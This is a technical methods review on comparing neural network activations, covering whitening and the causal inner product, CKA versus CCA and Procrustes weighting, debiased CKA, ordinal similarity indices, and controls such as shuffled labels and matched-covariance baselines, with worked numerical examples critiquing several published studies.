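Unrelated words form simplices just as easily. The averages of four lists of unrelated words are nearly orthogonal and, if the lists are equally long, have similar lengths, so they form a nearly regular tetrahedron. A corner's distance from the center can distinguish a real category from a random list. The average of 100 orthogonal vectors is a tenth as long as each vector, whereas words that share a component have a longer average. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but found them smaller than the one for animals.

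### The reply and the shuffled controls

One of the paper's authors replied that the emotion plot showed joy words in the plane of "sadness" and "emotion", and did not contain a vector for joy. When the author estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, the two had a cosine of 0.22, and sadness had a cosine of 0.68 with sadness minus joy. Neither pair is orthogonal, so joy and sadness are not an example of the hierarchical pattern.

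The cosine of 0.22 is also ten times the typical value at this width, but it may not reflect a shared emotional meaning. Gemma's vocabulary covers many languages and programming code, so any two lists of ordinary English words may have a positive cosine. Measuring the cosine between lists of unrelated English words would show how much of the 0.22 this effect explains.

The authors also rejected the critics' expectation that opposites should have a negative cosine. They consider joy and sadness causally separable, since some texts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, and their inner product is meant to make separable concepts orthogonal. This is a fair answer to the complaint about opposites, but it weakens orthogonality as evidence, because a zero cosine is then expected both for opposites like these and for unrelated concepts.

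Park and colleagues revised the paper in October 2024 and added three controls:

- *Random parents.* They paired each child with an unrelated parent. The parent was no longer orthogonal to the child minus the parent.
- *Shuffled vectors.* They reassigned the output vectors among the tokens at random, which keeps the overlap between word lists but removes their meaning. Orthogonality remained.
- *Shuffled vectors with separate words.* They estimated parent and child from different words, so that the lists no longer overlapped. Orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

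The second control confirms the critics' main point, since a meaningless hierarchy passed the original test. The third shows that the real vectors have structure that the shuffled ones lack. But that structure need not be a hierarchy, as the following calculation shows for a parent of 100 words and a child of 10. The calculation uses plain averages, which are simpler than the paper's estimates.

| Word vectors | Do the child's words belong to the parent's list? | Cosine of parent with child minus parent |
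|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Yes | 0 |
| Unrelated | No | −0.30 |
| One component in common, with 10% of the squared length | No | −0.09 |

In the last row, the child is an arbitrary selection of words from the category, such as ten randomly chosen animals. This selection comes much closer to orthogonality than the unrelated words do, although it is not a level in any hierarchy. Longer lists or a stronger shared component bring it closer still. The third control therefore shows only that animal words resemble one another, which was already clear. A test of whether "mammal" differs from an arbitrary subset of animals would compare it with random selections of the same number of animals.

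The 2025 version by Park and colleagues adds LLaMA-3 and still uses more than 900 WordNet concepts. Their conference slides compare the distances between concepts in the WordNet tree with the cosines of the real and the shuffled vectors. This is more informative than counting orthogonal pairs, because it shows whether the pairs with nonzero cosines are the ones close together in the tree.

### Later work with this inner product

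Researchers have continued to use the causal inner product, but the evidence that it is the right one is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each vector from a few learned directions, on output vectors. The directions corresponded to recognizable groups of words when the vectors were whitened, but the paper reports that they had no coherent meaning otherwise. This supports whitening output vectors before such an analysis, though the evidence comes from reading examples and does not test the causal interpretation.

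*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applied the inner product to 28 contrasts between languages in three multilingual models. It found the contrasts largely separable, with departures that reflect linguistic similarity, and a simplex-like arrangement within language families. Only the departures go beyond what whitening produces by default, and some of them may arise simply because contrasts share a language. Eight languages form 28 pairs. If the contrasts are those pairs, many share a language, and two contrasts that share one have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 even when the language vectors are orthogonal and equally long.

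Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whitening directly in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* and found no benefit when carrying concept directions from one language to another, across 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened each language's vectors with the covariance of its output vectors, rotated one space onto the other, and compared the transported direction with the true one. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of each covariance matrix but replaced its eigenvectors with random directions. Whitening with the real covariance beat rotation alone in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with the randomized one did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference).

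Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening here comes from dampening strong directions, regardless of what those directions represent. But with a rate near 50% and an average gain of only about 0.001 in cosine, there was hardly a benefit to explain. They also added 0.1 to every eigenvalue. If most eigenvalues were much smaller than that, neither version whitened the vectors much, so a tie would be unsurprising. The study used the variant of whitening that does not subtract the mean.

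Other results suggest that whitening output vectors can suppress the concept structure an analyst is looking for. In four models, Acharya and colleagues compared the output-vector differences of real concept pairs with those of random token pairs. The differences for real pairs lay more in high-variance directions, which whitening shrinks. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that successive principal components of word vectors separate a WordNet hierarchy from its broadest divisions to its finest. The paper attributes this to how often words appear near each other, and argues that hierarchical geometry is real but does not require exactly orthogonal concepts. If the broad divisions have the most variance, whitening with the covariance of those word vectors makes them no more prominent than the finest ones.

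### A covariance matrix from 600 states

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026) shows how too few inputs can affect a whitened cosine without making it collapse to zero. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues asked why training on harmless reasoning examples made two Qwen2.5 models more willing to fulfill harmful requests. At each layer, they computed the whitened cosine between the direction from incorrect to correct solutions and the direction from compliance to refusal. It was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model, and it averaged about −0.13 in the layers they link to safety decisions. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes activations away from refusal.

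They estimated each layer's covariance matrix from the activations for 600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and added a *ridge* of 0.001 to every eigenvalue. Six hundred centered vectors vary in at most 599 directions. The estimated variance in the remaining directions is zero, so the ridge raises their eigenvalues to 0.001.

| Model | Width | Directions with an estimated variance | Directions with only the ridge |
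|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | at most 599 | at least 1,449 (71%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | at most 599 | at least 2,985 (83%) |

Whitening weights each direction by one over the sum of its variance and the ridge, which is 0.001. A direction with variance 1 gets a weight of about 1, and a direction that the 600 prompts do not cover gets 1,000. Zhu and colleagues report that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue stays below 400,000 and take this as a sign of numerical stability. The computation may well be stable, but the ratio does not show whether 0.001 is close to the true variance in the uncovered directions.

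The unestimated directions can easily determine the whitened cosine. Suppose two unit vectors agree in a direction with variance 1, which holds 99% of their squared length, and are opposed in an unestimated direction, which holds the other 1%. Their raw cosine is 0.98. After weighting, the first direction contributes 0.99 to the dot product and the second contributes −10, so the whitened cosine is (0.99 − 10)/(0.99 + 10) = −0.82. All unestimated directions receive the same weight, so the similarity within them is just the ordinary cosine between the parts of the vectors that the 600 prompts didn't cover.

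The reasoning and refusal directions probably extend outside the span of the prompts. Zhu and colleagues computed them from the last token of complete responses, whereas the covariance describes the last token of prompts alone. Responses may vary strongly in directions where these prompts barely vary, and anything the reasoning and refusal directions share there would remain in their cosine.

The ridge did not necessarily create the negative values, since unrelated vectors confined to 1,449 equally weighted directions have a typical cosine of 0.026, well below 0.13. But the consistent sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer adds to the output of the previous one, so neighboring layers are not independent tests. Zhu and colleagues propose a method that penalizes movement along the refusal direction during training. It does not use the whitened cosine, so its success has to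 be judged by separate tests.

An analyst could check what the cosine measures by computing how much of each direction's weighted squared length comes from outside the span of the 600 prompts. Recomputing the cosine with ridges of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would show whether its sign depends on the ridge. Better reference data are also available, because Zhu and colleagues used about 3,200 response activations per layer in each model to find the two directions. That number is larger than the width of the 3B model and slightly smaller than that of the 7B model.

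## Comparing two networks or two layers

Linear CKA and its main alternatives for comparing two activation matrices already center the data. They differ mostly in how much weight they give to high-variance components. Correcting the activations first may therefore repeat a step that the score includes, or turn the score into a different one.

### The correction inside each score

Linear CKA is a weighted sum over pairs of principal components, one from each network. In the notation of Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, adapted slightly, it is

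CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σλ′ⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is the variance of X along its component i, and uᵢ lists the scores of all inputs on that component, scaled to length 1. The primed symbols are the same quantities for Y. If both networks contain the same component, its weight is proportional to its squared variance. A component with 50 times the variance of another therefore counts 2,500 times as much.

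*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) removes this weighting. It finds the direction in each network along which the inputs' scores correlate most strongly, then the next such pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This is equivalent to whitening both matrices and then rotating one onto the other. After whitening, all the variances in the formula above are equal, and CKA becomes

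Σρₖ² / √(p p′),

where the ρₖ are the canonical correlations and p and p′ are the numbers of whitened directions. When p and p′ are equal, this is the average squared canonical correlation, a common summary of CCA.

SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps only the leading principal components of each matrix before applying CCA, making it the two-network version of truncated whitening. A later variant, PWCCA, weights the canonical correlations by the variance they explain, which restores some of the information about variance that whitening removed.

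*Procrustes analysis* rotates one matrix to match the other as closely as possible. Its similarity score is

‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, so it gives more weight to the largest. The shape metrics of Williams and colleagues (2021) cover the range between Procrustes and CCA by whitening both matrices partially before the rotation. With no whitening they reduce to Procrustes, and with full whitening they depend only on the canonical correlations.

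| Score | Weight of a component with variance λ |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | λ² |
| Procrustes | λ |
| Shape metrics with partial whitening | Between λ and 1 |
| CCA | 1 |
| SVCCA | 1 for the leading components, 0 for the rest |

To see how much the weighting matters, suppose one component holds 50% of the variance and fifty others hold 1% each. The squared variances add up to 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255, and the small components contribute only 0.005 of this. The CKA between the data and the same data without the first component is

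0.005 / (√0.255 × √0.005) = 0.14.

The next table compares the full data with three reduced versions. The CCA column uses the formula for CKA after whitening.

| Compared with the full data | CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component removed | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| One small component removed | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| All fifty small components removed | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

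Half the variance remains in both the first and last rows, and Procrustes gives them the same score. CKA and CCA give opposite results. A network that kept only the first component would be nearly identical to the original by CKA, even though it had lost 50 of its 51 dimensions, while CCA would give a near-perfect score to a network that had lost only that component, and with it half the variance.

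### Adding a correction before the score

Centering beforehand changes none of these scores, because they all center the data already. Standardization and full whitening do not change CCA either, because CCA, unlike CKA, is invariant to invertible linear maps (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*).

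Whitening activations before computing CKA turns it into a form of CCA. This removes CKA's sensitivity to scale, the property for which Kornblith and colleagues recommended it. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, the score is also meaningless, because full whitening normally makes all inputs equally far apart in both networks, so their CKA is exactly 1 whatever the networks compute.

Dropping the smallest components before CKA has almost no effect, because they carry almost no weight in CKA. *Geometric Stability* tests a variant that first truncates both matrices to the number of components that explain 99% of the variance in at least one of them. When the first component was removed from synthetic data, CKA between the result and the original data was 0.273 without truncation and 0.274 with it.

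Removing the top component from both networks does change CKA, partly undoing the squared weighting. In the example above, the fifty remaining components have equal variance, so CKA and CCA give the same score. However, the first component of one network may not correspond to the first component of the other. If one encodes text length and the other encodes language, removing them deletes different information from each network before the comparison.

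RSA can also become linear CKA if the dissimilarity tables are centered. If D contains the squared Euclidean distances between all inputs and H is the centering matrix, then −½HDH is the table of dot products between centered activations. The cosine similarity of two tables centered this way is the linear CKA between the two sets of activations. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) confirmed this numerically in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. When they left the tables of Euclidean distances uncentered, a high score on one measure no longer implied a high score on the other. Studies that report "RSA with Euclidean distances" can differ in whether they center the tables.

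### How steeply variance counts

Cloos and colleagues derived what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one component k. With many inputs, the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the remaining components, and the scores between the original and the altered data are approximately

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² and Procrustes ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

In the example, replacing the first component with noise gives a CKA of 0.02 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.5, which are the squares of the values for deletion (0.14 and 0.71). The scores are lower than for deletion because the noise adds variance that the two versions do not share. The formulas closely matched calculations on five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys.

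Many studies report Procrustes as an angle, the arccosine of the similarity, because angles satisfy the requirements for a distance, such as the triangle inequality. The arccosine is very steep near a similarity of 1, so small components affect the angle strongly. If noise replaces one of the 1% components, CKA falls to 0.9996 and Procrustes similarity to 0.99. The angular score, rescaled so that 1 means identical, falls to 0.91.

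Because of the same weighting, two representations can have a high CKA without sharing all the task information. Cloos and colleagues started with a matrix of random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to a neural recording. Along the way, they tested whether a linear decoder could read the experimental variables from the matrix, such as whether the monkey was attending to color or motion. For recordings from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements, the matrix reached a CKA near 1 while the decoder still performed worse than it did on the real data. The matrix had acquired the high-variance components first, and some of the task information was in the lower-variance ones.

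The threshold for a good score also varied between datasets. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for good decoding on one prefrontal cortex dataset, but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same component variances, the components appeared at almost the same scores. The order in which components appear therefore depends largely on the variance spectrum and hardly at all on what the neurons encode.

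These experiments show that optimized noise can reach a high CKA, but a high score from an ordinary trained network may mean something different. Ordinary networks aren't trained to maximize their CKA with a brain recording, so one that scores 0.95 may well share more low-variance structure with the recording than the optimized noise did. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that their results reflect the behavior of both the score and the optimization method.

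*Geometric Stability* measures the effect of deleting the top components from synthetic data. The component variances fall off as 1/i², so the first component holds about 61% of the total. The table gives the similarity between the data before and after deletion.

| Components removed | CKA | Debiased CKA | Procrustes, as reported | Procrustes, by the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.262 | 0.389 | 0.62 |
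| 2 | 0.136 | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0.108 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.016 | −0.027 | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.003 | −0.075 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

The CKA values agree with the theory. The reported Procrustes values equal the share of variance that remains, but the paper's formula gives the square root of that share, shown in the last column. The published numbers therefore make Procrustes similarity look closer to CKA than it is. With five components removed, the correct Procrustes similarity is nearly eight times the CKA.

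### The block structure in wide and deep networks

A well-known finding about image classifiers turned out to depend on CKA's weighting. Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with different widths and depths, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They computed the CKA between every pair of layers in each network and plotted the values as a heatmap. The heatmaps of the wider and deeper networks had a large square of high values covering many consecutive layers, which the researchers called the *block structure*. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training set.

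The block in the heatmap mostly reflects agreement between the layers' first principal components, so it does not necessarily mean that dozens of layers represent images in nearly the same way. Within the block, a single principal component held most of the variance. When one component dominates both layers, CKA reduces to (u₁·u′₁)², the squared dot product of their first components. A heatmap of this quantity alone closely resembled the original, and removing the first component from every layer made the block almost vanish.

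A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), examined which images produce this component. Most images had small scores on it, but a few had scores orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in a second network that differed only in its random starting point. Recomputing CKA without the 10% of test images with the largest scores removed the block in all three networks tested this way. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

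A small calculation shows how so few images can have this effect. Suppose two layers represent 1,000 images in unrelated ways, and the activations in each layer have a typical length of 1 spread evenly over 50 directions, so that each direction has a variance of 0.02. If the activations for the same ten images shift by 10 along one further direction in both layers, that direction has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99. The CKA between the layers is then about 0.98, compared with about 0.05 without the ten images.

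There is good evidence that the block reflects something real in the network. When Nguyen and colleagues filled entire images with one shade of blue, the layers in the first network's block responded even more strongly than to the original photographs, but a plain white image had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern. Training with randomly altered colors reduced the block. Versions of CKA with other kernels, including one based on cosine similarity, also responded to the dominant images, although linear CKA produced the clearest blocks. The layers in the block may also be partly redundant, since deleting some of them hardly lowered accuracy in the 2020 experiments.

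However, the networks do not need the dominant component. When the researchers penalized any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance during training, the block disappeared and accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, accuracy rose slightly.

The block therefore reflects a real similarity between the layers, which share a strong response to a few images with a certain background. But the heatmap is misleading, because most readers would take it to mean that the layers also represent the other 90% of images alike. It provides little evidence about whether they do.

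The same images have the opposite effect on comparisons between networks. Nguyen and colleagues found that layers outside the block were often similar across networks, while layers inside it were unique to each network. If blue images dominate one network and white images dominate another, their CKA will be low even if the two networks represent most images similarly. Consistent with this, the training methods that weakened the block also made representations more similar across networks trained from different random starting points.

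These results come from large networks trained on small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues caution that language models trained on much larger and more varied data need separate study.

### Massive dimensions in a distillation study

*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) found a similar pattern in language models. The researchers trained a small student model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate a larger teacher, Qwen3-4B. One method for this pushes the student's hidden activations toward the teacher's, which requires deciding which student layer to pair with which teacher layer. They tested whether CKA could guide that choice.

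Before any training, the CKA between middle layers of the student and teacher models was as high as 0.99, although the student solved 24.5% of problems on a mathematics test and the teacher solved 82.9%. CKA averaged 0.98 in the middle region of the heatmap and varied little there, and many student layers best matched one of the same few teacher layers. A few dimensions with massive activations dominated these scores.

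When Yang and colleagues recomputed CKA without the massive dimensions, the best match for each student layer tended to be closer to the teacher layer at the same relative depth. But none of the teacher's layers 16 to 26 was the best match for any student layer, and the last layers of the two models still had a CKA of only 0.38. Removing the massive dimensions had an even larger effect on the cosine similarity that the training method optimizes, lowering it from 0.88 to 0.29 at the first training step.

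The mechanism is probably the same as in the image classifiers. Massive activations persist through many layers at the same few tokens, so if the activation matrix includes those tokens, they have the same effect as the blue images. Excluding them would test this explanation directly. The same mechanism may also have weakened CKA in the comparison of multilingual models.

Removing the massive dimensions from the training objective did not help. Training the student only to match the teacher's activations raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 46.2% within ten steps, but accuracy then fell to 11.3%. With the massive dimensions masked out of the objective, final accuracy was 5.6%. Both models ended far below their starting accuracy, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that the student needed those dimensions. The result does show that a correction can make a measurement more informative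 without improving a training objective.

### When only one network has outlying inputs

Outlying inputs raise CKA when both networks share them and lower it when only one network has them. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the points can change CKA greatly, and that an attacker can adjust the score almost at will without changing a network's behavior.

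For example, suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" whenever the first coordinate is positive. Moving ten dog images from 1 to 100 along that coordinate leaves every label the same, but those ten images then dominate the variance. CKA with the original network then depends mainly on how they differ from the rest.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 1,000 synthetic points and on a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 images. They moved 2% of the points, each in its own random direction, and left the rest in place. As the distance grew, CKA between the original and altered sets fell almost to zero.

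Two scores based on nearest neighbors also fell almost to zero, which is surprising because moving 2% of the points should leave most neighborhoods intact. The researchers attribute the drop to finding neighbors by dot product. A point very far from the origin has a large dot product with roughly half of the other points, so it counts as a nearest neighbor of each of them.

A low CKA therefore has at least two possible explanations, a general difference between the networks or a large difference on a few inputs. Inspecting the longest centered vectors in each matrix helps distinguish between them.

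### More dimensions than inputs

Standard CKA also has an upward bias that can make unrelated data look similar. If an analyst pairs the inputs of two systems at random, the average CKA over all possible pairings is exactly

√(PR × PR′) / (n − 1),

where PR and PR′ are the participation ratios of the two activation matrices, computed from the same n inputs. The reason is that every input's dot product with itself is positive. These diagonal entries add to the score however the inputs are paired.

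Two matrices of independent Gaussian noise, with 720 inputs and widths of 1,000 and 100,000, have an expected CKA of 0.76. The score approaches 1 as both widths grow.

This formula also shows that some corrections make the bias worse. Two matrices with participation ratios of 7 have an expected CKA of 0.01 when their 720 inputs are paired at random. If both matrices have a width of 512, whitening them raises the participation ratios to 512 and the expected CKA to 0.71. Standardization usually raises both too, but by less. A rise in CKA after such a correction is therefore not evidence that the correction uncovered shared structure.

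*Debiased CKA* removes the contribution of the diagonal. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and let K̃ and L̃ be the same tables with their diagonals set to zero. The method replaces each of the three terms in CKA with the unbiased estimate

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where 1 is a column of n ones. The second and third terms do the centering. For unrelated data the result scatters around zero, so it can be negative, and a small negative value does not mean that two networks are opposed. Because the estimate does not depend systematically on the number of inputs, Nguyen and colleagues could average it over batches of 256 images instead of holding a whole dataset in memory.

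Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. They compared two image classifiers with fMRI responses to 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 images. MEG records magnetic fields outside the head. As controls, they shuffled the brain responses among the images or replaced them with random numbers.

| Brain data | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
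|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About 0 |
| fMRI, shuffled | Slightly lower than with the correct order | About 0 |
| fMRI, correct order | High, and rising over the layers | Small but positive |
| MEG, correct order | The same as when shuffled | About 0 |

Standard CKA rose over the layers for the shuffled data as well as the real data, so the rise came from the shape of the data and is not evidence that later layers are more like the brain. For MEG, the debiased score showed no shared response to the images, at least with the sensors and time windows used.

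Debiasing leaves the weighting by squared variance in place. In the deletion table above, removing one component lowered the debiased score to 0.262, almost the same as the standard score. Debiasing does not solve the problem of dominant inputs either, since Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased estimate in their heatmaps and still found the blocks.

### Scores based on the order of distances

Soares and colleagues propose measures that use only the order of distances. Their *triplet similarity index* (TSI) is the share of input triplets A, B and C for which the same input, B or C, is closer to A in both networks. The *quadruplet similarity index* (QSI) instead compares the distance from A to B with the distance from C to D.

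Both measures limit the effect of outlying inputs. If 2% of 1,000 inputs change arbitrarily, 94.1% of all triplets contain none of them, so the TSI between the original and altered data is at least 0.941. In the test described above, the TSI stayed close to that bound while CKA fell sharply. For unrelated data without ties, both measures have an expected value of 0.5 at any width and sample size. Standard CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA varied over nearly their whole range in the same test. The advantage over debiased CKA is smaller because it also has a stable baseline, at zero.

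One comparison is less convincing. The researchers measured how well image and text vectors agree in three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. TSI and QSI rose with size, as expected, but CKA fell between the medium and the large model. They attribute the drop to CKA's sensitivity to width, which increased from 512 to 768. But the known bias raises CKA as width grows, so it cannot explain the drop by itself.

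Ordinal measures also discard information about size. In one of the paper's examples, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large, and the last point moves to D + 1. TSI stays at 1, while QSI drops to 1/3, which the paper presents as evidence that QSI detects the change. But that drop depends on exact ties. If the last point moves to D + 1.01 instead, the distances keep their order and QSI also stays at 1, although the gap between the last two points has shrunk by almost half.

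A few dimensions can still dominate TSI, even though it limits the influence of a few inputs. If both networks share one component that holds 99% of the variance, that component determines the order of most distances in each network, and TSI will be high even if everything else differs. The analyst still has to decide whether to include such a component in the comparison.

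## Choosing a procedure and testing the result

The choice of correction depends on the research question, so before computing any scores, the analyst should write down which differences between inputs matter. For example, the criterion could be that two prompts are similar if they share a topic, whatever their length or tone. A goal like "find the structure of this layer" is too vague to guide the later steps, because length and tone are also structure.

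### From the question to a correction

1. Name what should make two inputs similar. List the nuisance properties and record them for every input.
2. Choose a score that fits the question. Euclidean distance, for example, ignores an offset, so it needs no centering.
3. Run the diagnostics on the same layer, token positions and kind of input as the planned comparison.
4. Apply the weakest correction that addresses the fault, then run the diagnostics again.
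5. Write down what the correction can erase, and check that the property under study is not on that list.
6. Test the result with the controls described below.

| Fault | Weakest correction | What it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing |
| Extreme values at a few tokens | Leave out those tokens | Anything specific to those positions |
| A large offset | Compare raw cosines with a baseline, or center | With centering, whatever the reference inputs share |
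| One coordinate with very high variance | Standardize, with a small constant added to each standard deviation | Differences in scale between coordinates |
| A dominant direction spread over many coordinates | Remove that component, after checking what it encodes | Everything along that direction |
| Correlated nuisance variation that the analyst can measure separately | Whiten with a shrunken covariance of that variation | Any signal that varies in the same directions |

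The weakest correction is the one that changes the least apart from the fault.

### Judging raw cosines against a baseline

An analyst can often leave the activations raw and measure the cosine between unrelated items. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for the vector that each transformer layer adds to a token's activations. It measured the cosine between the vectors that neighboring layers add at the same token, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the cosine averaged about −0.2 for many neighboring layers, which suggests that each layer partly reverses what the previous one added.

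To judge whether −0.2 is unusual, Patrawala and colleagues needed to know how much such cosines vary by chance. Independent random vectors of width 4,096 have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.016. But the vectors that layers add in Llama 3.1 8B do not use all directions equally, since 500 to 800 components account for 80% of their variance. The researchers therefore paired one layer's vector at one token with the next layer's vector at a different token. These mismatched pairs had a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice that of random vectors. The researchers counted a same-token cosine as a reversal if it was −0.1 or lower, which is about three standard deviations below the mismatched mean.

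This cutoff lies in the valley between two peaks in the same-token cosines, a larger one near −0.2 and a smaller one near 0.1. They used the baseline only as a separate check.

The mismatched-token baseline also helps detect constant offsets, which centering would remove. If neighboring layers always added constant vectors pointing in opposite directions, mismatched tokens would have negative cosines too. Their mean cosine is close to zero, so a constant offset is an unlikely explanation for the −0.2. Pooling many layers could hide offsets whose effects on the cosine have opposite signs, so computing a baseline for each pair of layers is safer.

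The cutoff of −0.1 does not apply to whole activation vectors, whose shared offset can give unrelated tokens a cosine of 0.6 or more. A cosine of 0.65 might then be remarkable or ordinary, depending on how widely the cosines of mismatched pairs vary. Comparing scores with a baseline also can't change which pairs rank highest, so if one dimension determines the ranking, the data still need a correction.

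### Reference data separate from the evaluated pairs

Using the same inputs to estimate a correction and to test it can produce the result by construction. Suppose an analyst randomly labels half of n inputs A and the other half B, subtracts the mean of B from the mean of A, and projects all inputs onto that difference. The groups will differ along this axis even though the labels are random, because the analyst chose the axis to separate them.

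The size of this false separation depends on the covariance eigenvalues λᵢ. The squared distance between the two group means averages 4Σλᵢ/n, and the variance within each group along the axis is about Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the groups is therefore about

2√(PR/n),

where PR is the participation ratio. For 2,000 inputs that vary equally in 4,096 directions, the gap is 2.9 standard deviations. Two equal bell curves have separate peaks once their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, so a plot would show two clusters for meaningless labels. With a participation ratio of 7, the gap would be only 0.1. Whitening with a covariance from other data typically raises the participation ratio, so it makes this error more likely. On new inputs, the average gap is zero.

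The analyst should estimate the mean, standard deviations, components, covariance and any projection axis on reference inputs, then apply them unchanged to the evaluation inputs. Paraphrases of the same sentence should go into the same set, as should prompts from the same template. The analyst can then swap the two sets and repeat the analysis.

Splitting the data makes the estimated mean only slightly less accurate. With 1,000 reference inputs, the squared error of the mean is about 0.1% of the total variance. Estimating a covariance matrix requires several times as many inputs as dimensions, so a study with enough data for centering may have too little for whitening.

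### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and matched covariance

Shuffling the labels shows how large a difference between groups arises by chance. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2020) describes a suitable measure, the average dissimilarity between categories minus the average dissimilarity within them. With cosine similarity, the equivalent is the average similarity within categories minus the average between them. The analyst computes this difference for the real labels and again after each of K shuffles. If b shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1). When a correction uses the labels, as within-group whitening does, the analyst has to repeat the correction for each shuffle.

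The shuffled units must be interchangeable. If every prompt about law comes from one of two templates and every prompt about medicine from one of two others, a difference between the topics could reflect the templates' wording. The analyst should then shuffle whole templates. But four templates can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. With ten templates per topic, there are 92,378 ways to split them into two equal groups.

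Two groups can differ significantly on a distance measure even when their averages are the same. Nili and colleagues give an example in which both categories have the same mean, but one has no spread and the other has a variance of 1. The typical distance is 1 between the categories, 0 within the first and √2 within the second. Subtracting the average within-category distance from the between-category distance gives 1 − √2/2 = 0.29, which looks like separation. Squared distances avoid this error because they give 1 − (0 + 2)/2 = 0. Cross-validated distances also avoid it.

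An untrained network shows how much of a pattern comes from the architecture and the inputs. Two prompts about law share many words, so even random weights may give them similar activations. If the trained network shows no larger difference than an untrained copy, the result is not evidence of learning. Training checkpoints can serve a similar purpose. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent reversal between neighboring layers after 5% of training, but one had begun to appear by 21%. This is good evidence that training produces the reversal, although the network had already had some training at the 5% checkpoint.

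Synthetic data with matched covariance show what the mean and covariance produce without any clusters. If Xc is the centered activation matrix and g is a column of n independent standard normal numbers, then

μ + Xcᵀg/√n

is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data. Drawing many such vectors gives a synthetic dataset, to which the analyst applies the whole procedure. If a pattern is equally strong in the synthetic data, its presence in the real data is not evidence of anything beyond the mean and covariance. The near-orthogonality that whitening produces would fail this test.

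### Other settings, other samples and outside evidence

A conclusion should also hold for nearby values of D, several amounts of shrinkage and different samples of inputs. The analyst should choose these settings in advance and report the results for all of them.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, recommend estimating sampling error by resampling inputs and neurons together. They study an unnormalized distance related to CKA. The upper bound on its expected squared error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space. A comparison based on natural images therefore doesn't need an enormous sample just because images have many dimensions. Resampling becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, so they suggest a permutation test in that case. In an artificial network,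 the analyst usually records every unit, so resampling only the inputs is often enough.

Evidence from outside the activations is the best test of whether a correction made a score more meaningful. Human similarity ratings, which Timkey and van Schijndel used to compare corrections, suit studies of word or sentence meaning. For studies of transfer between languages, performance in the other language is more relevant.

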